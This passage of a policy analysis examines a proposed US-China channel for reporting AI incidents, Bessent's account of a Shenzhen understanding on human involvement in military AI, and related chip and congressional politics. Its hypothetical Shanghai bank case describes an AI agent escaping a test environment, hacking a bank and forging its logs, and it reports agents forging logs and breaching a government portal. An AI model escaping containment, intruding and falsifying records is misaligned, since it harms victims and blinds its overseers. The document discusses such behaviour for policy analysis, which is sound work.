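In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate so that an accident is less likely to start a conflict. Unlike arms control, the channel does not limit either country's AI or provide a way to verify or enforce anything. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at a Brookings event in October that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, partly because negotiators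 lack the necessary data (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

### What counts as an incident

Bessent first proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, and by November he was speaking of "serious" ones. This wording leaves unclear which incidents would qualify. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

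Experts differ widely on how serious an incident would have to be to trigger the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on cases that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. July's break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

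A low reporting threshold would require officials to send many reports, some embarrassing, and recipients might stop reading them closely, while a high threshold might delay the first message until after the damage. At the Brookings event, Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already in the news, and work out detailed rules as they went. Officials could then learn how the other side classifies incidents before they have to rely on that knowledge in an emergency.

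Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can report its own accident, but it is unlikely to report an attack it ordered. The victim may still want to ask who was responsible, so the channel has to carry questions as well as admissions. In their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly promised to tell each other about accidents with their own weapons and about unidentified objects that their missile warning systems detected.

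Some incidents may involve neither country's models. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines that China learns of a strange AI system built by a company in a third country. The system is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. A rule that each government reports only on its own companies would not cover this case.

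### Who answers

US Trade Representative Greer said in September that most governments have no department for AI, so it is unclear whom to contact when something goes wrong, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI and national security. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department has a formal AI portfolio, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. However, diplomats who work on nuclear weapons are not an obvious choice for diagnosing a fault in a hospital's computers.

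Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, either in existing safety institutions or in new regulators. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao wants designated contacts, emergency procedures and agreed classes of incident. Godek and Elmgren propose the most detailed design in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, with a coordinating group and several subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

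Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels for physical military AI, such as drones. Jiang Tianjiao would create a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Separate lines make sense because a drone collision and a bank failure require different experts. But in the first hour it may be unclear whether an incident is military, so the duty officers on each line must be able to pass messages to the other line.

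They also need a quick way to reach senior officials. Sisson says that both leaders should soon be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Most other incidents should not need to reach them, since a president can add little to technical work such as blocking a list of computer addresses.

### What a message would contain

Under Jiang's proposal, one government would at a minimum tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last label may be the most useful, because it is often all that officials can honestly say in the first hour.

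A message would be more useful if it contained facts the recipient could check, such as when the activity began, which servers it came from and whether the sender had stopped it. Neither government has published a form for such messages. An agreed form in both languages would help, since "loss of control" and "controllable" can mean different things in Washington and Beijing.

The recipient also has to know that a message is genuine. AI can imitate an official's voice, and an attacker could send a false all-clear while an attack continued. The Moscow-Washington hotline avoided this problem with encrypted text, using keys that each government delivered through its embassy. American and Chinese officials could likewise exchange digital keys in person and send regular test messages.

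Neither government has announced a deadline for replies. A single deadline would work badly, because an officer can confirm receipt within minutes while an investigation may take days. A better rule would require a quick acknowledgement that the officer can send without a superior's approval, followed by updates at fixed intervals.

Even a very quick reply would be too slow for some exchanges between machines. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A message between officials cannot prevent the first automated exchange, but it can influence what people decide next.

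Companies will often know about an incident first. Triolo therefore thinks each government must require its major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically before the two governments can agree on when to notify each other. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, similarly proposed a secure channel to Beijing in a plan that also included safety standards and the reporting of serious failures, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

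### An example: a bank in Shanghai

Suppose transfers at a medium-sized bank in Shanghai begin to fail at 2 a.m. An intruder moves through the bank's network faster than a human could and changes its method whenever staff block it. The traffic comes from rented servers in two other countries, and traces in the bank's records suggest that an American AI model is involved.

The cause is an AI agent that has escaped from a closed test environment, where an American company was testing it on hacking exercises. Nobody in Beijing knows this. At first nobody at the company knows either, because the agent has forged its logs, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

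Without a channel, Chinese officials have to guess whether the intruder is an American intelligence operation, a criminal using a rented model or a runaway system. If they suspect Washington, they might accuse it publicly or order a cyberattack in return. According to the Brookings work on AI crises, retaliation can make the original crisis worse, and a military response using AI adds another system that could fail.

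With a working channel, the duty officer in Beijing sends the server addresses to Washington at 2:40 and asks whether anyone recognises the activity. Washington acknowledges the message by 2:50, marks the case as under investigation and passes the addresses to American AI and cloud companies. Shortly before 4:00, one company matches an address to an account that its test agent opened.

Washington then writes that the agent belongs to an American company, that no US agency ordered the activity, and that the company will cut off the agent's access at 4:15. It also lists other addresses the agent has used so that Chinese banks can block them. The traffic stops on time, and the bank opens in the morning with a backlog of transfers.

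The exchange may have saved a second bank from the same intruder. It also gave officials in Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating against a government that had not attacked them.

Beijing would still have reasons for suspicion. If American spies had been caught inside the bank, Washington might have sent the same message. The promised shutdown shows that the Americans found the source, but it would also have happened on time if they had been running the operation themselves. Beijing would want to know which company was responsible and what the agent had copied, and the company's lawyers might resist disclosing this. A joint review could compare the bank's records with the company's, although the agent forged some of the company's records.

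Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but he found it unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. He had real cases in mind, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government data portal.

The case is harder if the victim is an American bank and the agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone could have downloaded the model, so Beijing might truthfully deny responsibility and still not know who was using it. It would have no account to close, and at most it might offer advice from the model's developer on how to detect or confuse the agent.

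### What earlier hotlines teach

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent messages to Moscow by commercial telegraph. Ruhl quotes the ambassador recalling that his staff could only pray the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link the following year. It was a teleprinter connection that ran over a cable, with a radio backup, according to a column in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Written messages gave translators time and left both sides with a record. Leaders used the link during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

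The 1963 agreement created a hotline but did not oblige either side to report an accident. The 1971 agreement added that duty and required advance warning of some missile launches. Ruhl proposes an AI version that would cover accidents and might also require advance notice of major training runs or new AI-enabled military systems. Governments would find advance notice much harder to accept than accident reports because it would reveal their plans to a rival.

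The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a better model for everyday work. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open these offices, which operate around the clock. They mostly exchange routine notices, such as those arms control treaties require, in fixed formats, so the staff already know how to use the system when a crisis comes. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the link for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to send a warning about Russian interference in the US election, which Moscow never admitted.

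The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals, set up in 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces, added in 2008. According to Ruhl, Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, reportedly used the defence link in 2020 to calm Chinese fears of a surprise American attack. He told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. Ruhl admits that it is hard to judge how well hotlines work, because governments keep most crisis messages secret.

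The failures of US-China hotlines are better known than their successes. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, even though a hotline between the capitals had existed for a year. In February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call, and he fears the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident.

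### Why a line can exist and go unused

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence partly to how China makes decisions. Junior officers have little freedom to respond to Americans on their own, and nobody wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which she says may take days or longer. An AI channel staffed by equally cautious officials would have the same problem, even with excellent equipment.

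The two governments also disagree about when to talk. American officials want a crisis line most when relations are bad, but for China, answering a call at such times can be a political concession. After the United States shot down the balloon, China's defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. China had also suspended military contacts in protest the year before.

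Some Chinese officials also object that military hotlines encourage American patrols near China by making them safer. They could similarly view an AI channel as permission for American companies to run dangerous tests and apologise afterwards. This objection would be weaker if Chinese companies also had accidents to report.

Godek and Elmgren find a more encouraging precedent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. But China cut off these meetings, along with other contacts, in 2022. Regular meetings may help officials get used to answering one another, but they do not guarantee that either side will answer in a political crisis.

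The two governments could solve part of the problem with a rule that authorises duty officers in advance to acknowledge a message and pass on technical facts. The officers would then not have to wait for their leaders to agree on a political position. Beijing would have to delegate more authority than it usually does, and nothing published since September suggests that it has agreed to this.

### Objections to reporting

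A government that reports an incident may reveal a weakness. In the Shanghai example, the United States tells China that a company's test environment failed, and a longer explanation might show how to break out of similar ones. Triolo says the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could limit the first message to what the agent is doing and how to stop it, leaving out how the model works. The victim often already knows much of what such a message would contain. But limiting technical detail would not remove the reporting government's risk of embarrassment at home.

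False reports are another problem, because a government risks little by lying when nobody can verify its claims. It could stage an attack and call it an accident or blame criminals. Supporters can reply that checkable details make lying harder and that a government caught in a lie would be less credible next time. This is a good answer for minor, repeated incidents, but a much weaker one for a single large attack, where the attacker might gladly sacrifice its credibility. Officials should therefore treat a message as one piece of evidence and continue their own investigations.

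Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considers the notification system easily achievable but asks whether the governments would use it effectively. He also notes that private companies are absent, though they operate many of the systems most likely to cause an incident. Godek and Elmgren would bring industry into the subgroups, and Triolo would require companies to report to their own governments. Under either measure, a company would have little reason to be frank if it expected punishment or feared that a foreign rival would see its report. Governments could offer some protection for prompt reports, but this would mean being more lenient towards companies that make mistakes.

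American opponents of a binding AI deal have less reason to object to the channel. The R Street Institute, for instance, counted crisis channels among the goals that would not constrain American AI development.

### Is the channel running?

By early December 2026, neither government had announced that the channel was open. On November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

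Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, but the article does not report that a channel had opened. Bessent discussed the results in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, does not mention the channel either.

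The public record contains only an agreement to build the channel, with no named office, opening date or reported test. Officials may have exchanged contact details or tested a connection in private.

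## The Shenzhen meeting and human control of military decisions

In September both governments promised another exchange on AI in November, but there is no public record that it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government put this in writing, and Chinese accounts of the meeting mention only human control of AI in general.

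### Bessent's aims for the dialogue

At the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on November 10, Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying the work had begun "at President Trump's direction".

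The exchange on testing was new. The September texts had promised only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", though MacCarthy and Schonander had proposed comparing tests in the summer. The exchange is hard to reconcile with Trump's remark in September that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". Trump may have meant the models themselves, since officials can describe a test without handing over the model. But Bessent did not specify which tests, and the US government classifies its tests of how well models can hack.

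He also wanted to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", so the American side was thinking about human control nine days before the presidents met, though he did not mention weapons in that sentence. He warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, but the report includes no reply from him on testing. A China Daily editorial two days later supported dialogue on AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

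In a November 24 column for Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This goes further than Bessent's exchange, because two governments can compare their tests without requiring any company to pass them.

### The round promised for November

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced in September that the next round would take place in November. On November 17 EconoTimes still described it as upcoming. A few days later United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date. It also said that officials were preparing the round under the trade consultation mechanism and had talked in person and online about the agenda and participants.

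The newspaper named no source for the date. It also reported that the two sides had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, whereas both official texts specified November. The date may still be right, but this report is the only source for it.

No public account up to December 5 confirms that the round took place. On December 4 Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who had led the Chinese side in New York, met Ian Bremmer, the president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, in Beijing. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, He Lifeng praised the results of the trade consultations. The newspaper's report does not mention an AI round.

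Officials may have postponed the round or held it quietly. A meeting between Bessent and He would probably have become public, since both governments reported the New York session almost at once, but a meeting of technical staff could easily have gone unnoticed. Washington may also count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and ifeng reported that he planned to make super intelligence a main subject of talks with the Chinese side there.

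Other official contacts in November dealt mostly with trade. Bessent, Greer and He spoke by video on November 6. In the Chinese account, carried by the business news service Yicai, the Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent American economic restrictions. The account does not mention AI. On November 12 the Communist Party's International Department held another mixed meeting in Beijing, with Chinese officials and American political and business figures. Xinhua's report of the meeting, relayed by the Turkish outlet Anews (2026), does not mention AI either.

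### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump talked about Iran, energy and farm sales in his opening remarks. The only accounts of what the two men said about AI came later, from Xinhua, Trump and Bessent, and these accounts differ.

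Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government republished on its website, contains one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words in Washington in September. The sentence does not mention armed forces or weapons, and it describes what the countries should do, not what they had agreed to do. Xinhua does not report a reply from Trump on AI.

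Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in his remarks at the summit. These statements are compatible if he meant that Washington and Beijing could agree on rules between themselves without an international body. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made the same distinction in September.

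At a White House press conference on November 20, Trump said the two countries could work together in the future on safeguards for super intelligence. He called them the only leading players and added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times (2026). The newspaper's report does not mention military decisions.

Only Bessent's account includes an agreement on military decisions. He told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In a later version from the same interview, in a Reuters report on AsiaOne, the two countries accept that a person must take part in any decision to begin a major operation. Bessent described the agreement as one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would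 not affect it.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The two governments did agree on a text that day, a joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen. The three governments published versions that differed mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The declaration has four points, none of which mentions AI (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026). The last point repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks.

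In his earlier statements, Bessent was right that something had happened but tended to make it sound firmer than the later texts did. Beijing confirmed the AI talks he announced in May, but the "protocol" he described then never appeared, and his September "notification mechanism" became a "communication channel". Judging by that record, Xi and Trump probably did discuss human control of military AI, and Xi may well have agreed with the principle. It is much less clear that he accepted a rule about "major military actions".

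Beijing's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong, because its first account of the Lima meeting also left out a point about military AI that it published hours later. The public record contains no such correction after Shenzhen. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* nevertheless presented the understanding as a US-Chinese agreement that "introduces shared safeguards", though it noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

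### What "major" and "involved" would have to mean

Bessent's versions have different consequences. If humans must take part in "any military decisions", the rule covers a single drone choosing a target, but if AI may not act alone in "major military actions", the drone might be exempt. If the rule applies only to launching a major operation, a general could approve an offensive and then leave AI to choose every target.

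The Czech analysis *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the same question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike. The difference matters most for large groups of drones, because nobody can review hundreds of targets one by one as fast as the drones find them.

"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the target or the danger of escalation. These tests can produce different results. One missile fired at empty sea near Taiwan might kill nobody and still start a war, while a day of drone attacks in an existing war might kill hundreds without changing its course. The danger of escalation is the most useful test for preventing a war between the United States and China, but it is also the hardest to define, because commanders often learn what the other side considers an escalation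 only after they have acted.

Defensive weapons are another problem. A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so navies let some systems fire automatically once the crew has switched them on. Neither country would give up this capability. But if such a system mistakes an airliner or a manned patrol aircraft for a missile, the result could be very serious. An agreement would have to either exempt these systems or count the decision to switch them on as human involvement.

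Cyberattacks are harder to classify. An AI agent could disable a power grid without any troop movement, and an intelligence agency might be running it instead of the armed forces. It is unclear from Bessent's words whether this would be a "military action". Excluding cyberattacks would leave a large gap, because so much of the year's diplomacy concerned AI-aided hacking.

"Involved" is an even weaker word than "control". A person is involved if they receive a report, can cancel an attack, or must approve it before it starts. Someone who has ten seconds to cancel an attack and no independent information is involved only formally. The American glossary's standard of "meaningful human control" is much stricter.

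Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thought there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start, escalate or prolong a war. In the unofficial dialogues, Jacquelyn Schneider's war games for the Brookings-Tsinghua group and the exercises in Thailand had both covered AI weapons that malfunction. Officials could use these scenarios to test a definition by asking whether the proposed rule would have stopped the error in each one.

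### Broader and weaker than the nuclear pledge

Under the Lima pledge of 2024, humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's understanding would cover far more, because most military action is conventional. A binding version adopted by both countries would disprove the Council on Foreign Relations' view that nuclear weapons are "likely a class of one".

The agreement reported after Shenzhen is much less well documented than the Lima sentence. Officials had negotiated that sentence, and both governments published it. After Shenzhen, one American official described an agreement in his own words on television, so a future Chinese or American government could not establish what the other side had promised.

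Human control is also a harder subject for conventional forces than for nuclear weapons. Very few people can order the use of nuclear weapons, and they would do it rarely, if ever, so requiring a person to give the order would constrain them little. Conventional forces make thousands of decisions a day, many of which fall to junior officers, and speed often decides who survives. Requiring a person to approve each decision could put an army at a disadvantage, so each country would want to know whether the other was following the same rule.

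The declaration with Putin offered a chance to strengthen the older pledge. Sun Chenghao had hoped to bring Russia into that pledge, and the three presidents were already discussing nuclear risks, but they did not include human control of nuclear weapons in the text. The talks they promised may still address the issue. However, China has resisted nuclear negotiations with Washington and Moscow for years, and a Chinese specialist told Global Times that three-way negotiations were neither fair nor realistic at this stage.

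### What the two militaries would have to change

Both countries could probably accept the understanding without changing much. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it permits autonomous weapons that pass a review by senior officials.

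China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but described them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it listed features such as no human control at any point in the task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that chose its own targets would not fit that description if a person could switch it off. Both documents are several years old, and either military may have changed its practice since.

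The military programmes create pressure against human control. Liao said that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. A human check slows decisions down. If each military feared that the other had removed its check, each would be under pressure to remove its own. A shared rule could reduce this pressure only if each side had some reason to believe that the other was following it.

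### Whether anyone could check

An outside observer generally cannot tell whether a person approved a strike, because the missile looks the same on radar either way. The evidence is in command records and software, which both militaries keep secret and could falsify. A software update could also let a weapon that waits for approval fire without it. TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance.

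Indirect evidence would help a little. If drones keep attacking new targets after the other side has jammed their radio links, no operator can be approving those targets at that moment. But a commander may have authorised beforehand attacks on everything in the area, which could count as human involvement under a loose definition. Intelligence agencies might also learn something from exercises and training manuals.

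A more realistic aim would be for each side to explain its rules and account for accidents. The two militaries could exchange written policies on autonomous weapons, though China had not published one when Schneider raised the matter in January 2025. They could also adopt the standards for investigating accidents that the experts in Thailand worked on. These steps would not prove that a human had approved a particular attack, but they would let each side compare what the other says with what it sees.

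The trade mechanism that Bessent and He run is not well suited to this work. A new working group on crisis communication and prevention may be a better place. Defence officials from the two countries held its first meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA attended and discussed ways to exchange information promptly in a crisis. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement, and the report does not mention AI.

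The meeting followed a promise in September of a memorandum on military crisis communication, and was part of a wider recovery in military contacts. In August, the commanders responsible for China's forces around Taiwan and American forces in the Pacific met in Canada for the first such talks in person in two years. If the presidents want their militaries to apply an understanding on AI, these commanders would need to know what it means.

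### The chip rule of November 16

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Until then, Chinese developers that could not import these chips could often rent them in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. The new rule is meant to close this route and also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries.

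The Commerce Department issued the rule, but Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent's department therefore helped write a new restriction on Chinese AI while he was preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing. This lets him see both policies closely, but his Chinese counterparts will find it hard to separate the AI dialogue from the restrictions.

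A dispute in Washington also led to the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese agent. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a company tied to the woman, which US authorities were investigating for possible chip smuggling. Bessent later played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said the subject had not come up with Xi.

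After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that "the remote access has been curtailed". Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and he said they had ordered few because China was building its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He also wanted American laboratories to stay ahead, which he saw as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

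China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), but Beijing did not cancel the summit. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson again criticized the restrictions on overseas computing power and advanced semiconductors on December 1, calling them an attempt to suppress China's AI development and interfere with its cooperation with other countries. The spokesperson also said Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets had no factual basis.

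The timing of the chip rule went against Xiao Qian's proposal that neither government should impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the presidents still met. This supports the American argument that talks need not delay export controls, though the evidence is incomplete because nobody has shown that the working-level AI round also went ahead. If officials postponed it, the chip rule would be an obvious possible reason, but no evidence connects the two.

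Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent would probably accept that description. Beijing's difficulty is that the American measures took effect through published rules, while the joint work on risk was mostly promises to talk.

### What is planned for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. It would be their fourth in-person meeting this year. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

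The published plans for the meeting are mainly about trade. The presidents still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. Washington says Beijing has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths to American companies, Sky News Arabia reported, citing the Financial Times. The two governments were also arguing about an American warning on November 30 that companies could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they comply with US sanctions or export controls.

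Neither the reports on Miami nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen gives a date for more AI talks. According to Xinhua, the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", the phrase they adopted in May. Officials could use that plan to put the military understanding in writing or set a date for the next AI round, but Xinhua did not report what the plan would contain or when it would be ready.

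## Whether support for dialogue has held across administrations and parties

Two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have argued that Washington remains willing to talk to China about AI when administrations change. In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao wrote of "a shared recognition in Washington" that engagement is necessary, whichever party is in power. R. David Edelman said in the Brookings podcast that the presidents' decision to discuss AI despite their rivalry showed "real nonpartisan continuity across administrations".

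Sun based his claim on the Busan meeting, where only the Chinese side publicly mentioned cooperation on AI. Edelman cited an earlier meeting, the Sunnylands summit in California, where Barack Obama complained to Xi about hacking. He argued that leaders who distrust each other still conclude that they must discuss a technology that could destabilise their relationship.

The continuity of support for dialogue is easy to overstate, because "engagement" can mean talking to China about AI, signing a binding agreement with it or selling it better chips. Many American politicians favour talks but oppose both binding limits and chip sales.

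### Biden's aims and Trump's

The two administrations described similar aims. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in a January 2026 essay for Asialink that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the grave risks to security. Bessent said in November that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

Both administrations also kept chips out of the AI talks. In 2024 Washington rejected trading chips for safety promises, as Singer noted for the Carnegie Endowment. In September 2026 Trade Representative Greer called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the negotiations, ABP Live reported. Trump did change chip policy by allowing H200 sales that Biden's rules would have blocked, but he did not ask for Chinese safety measures in return.

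The best evidence against the claim is the 28-month gap between the official rounds in Geneva and New York. Biden was president for the first eight of those months and Trump for the other 20. In early May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wrote that no follow-on discussions on AI had taken place since Busan. An administration that saw an ongoing need for talks would probably have tried to hold some in its first year, or at least asked for them publicly.

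Governments may act on the need for dialogue only when a danger becomes pressing, which would explain why the Trump administration agreed to talks soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens Edelman's claim to say only that administrations of either party will talk to China about AI once they are worried enough, and two administrations are too few to establish even that.

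The official line moved quickly in the spring of 2026, as Bessent's statements show. In late April he criticised Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, for inviting Chinese scientists to a discussion of AI's dangers. He argued that the real danger was a country other than the United States setting the world's standard, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). About two weeks later Bessent announced official talks and ranked them among the Beijing summit's three most important achievements, aisafetychina reported.

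Bessent's statements were partly consistent. His plan in May to spread American values suggests that he may have seen talks as a way to set the standard he had defended in April. In November, Frudd (2026) reports in The Epoch Times, he again separated the race from the agreement on military decisions, calling them "two very different" matters and saying the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

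A week before Xi's visit in September, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, according to the L.A. Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Trump called the growing worries about AI a "hoax" that week. On the day of the summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), according to the L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). After Shenzhen, he favoured regulations that would be "moderate" and not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd.

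Support within this administration for talks seems to depend heavily on Bessent, who preferred modest, voluntary guardrails and dealt with the Chinese side himself. If he left, his successor might not treat AI as a priority.

### Congress in 2025

Members of Congress who wanted more dialogue in 2025 mostly wanted it between the two countries' militaries. In September, four House members made what was by then a rare trip to Beijing: Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, fellow Democrats Ro Khanna and Chrissy Houlahan, and Republican Michael Baumgartner. Smith wanted the kind of dialogue that Washington and Moscow had kept up during the Cold War. He cited rapid change in AI, drones, cyber and space as one reason, according to The Irish Times' *'We're still talking past each other'* (2025). Dawn quoted a remark from the visit that the two countries needed "a better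 conversation about de-conflicting those things".

That year's legislation aimed to deny technology to China. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to stop American developers from advancing AI capabilities in China, according to a legislative tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026). In November, the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton proposed a Senate resolution supporting limits on chip sales, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). The resolution would be non-binding, and The Lobby News' *A resolution affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States' advantage* (2025) lists no recorded vote on it. Zhang (2026) found in *A Congress Approaching Midterms that Reacts to Turbulent U.S.-China Relations* that bills mentioning China made up a larger share of all legislation in the second half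 of 2025.

The House select committee on China, set up to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has the clearest record. In May 2025 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat at the time, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to give the AI Safety Institute a larger role in confronting China's progress in AI. The committee's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025) describes their letter.

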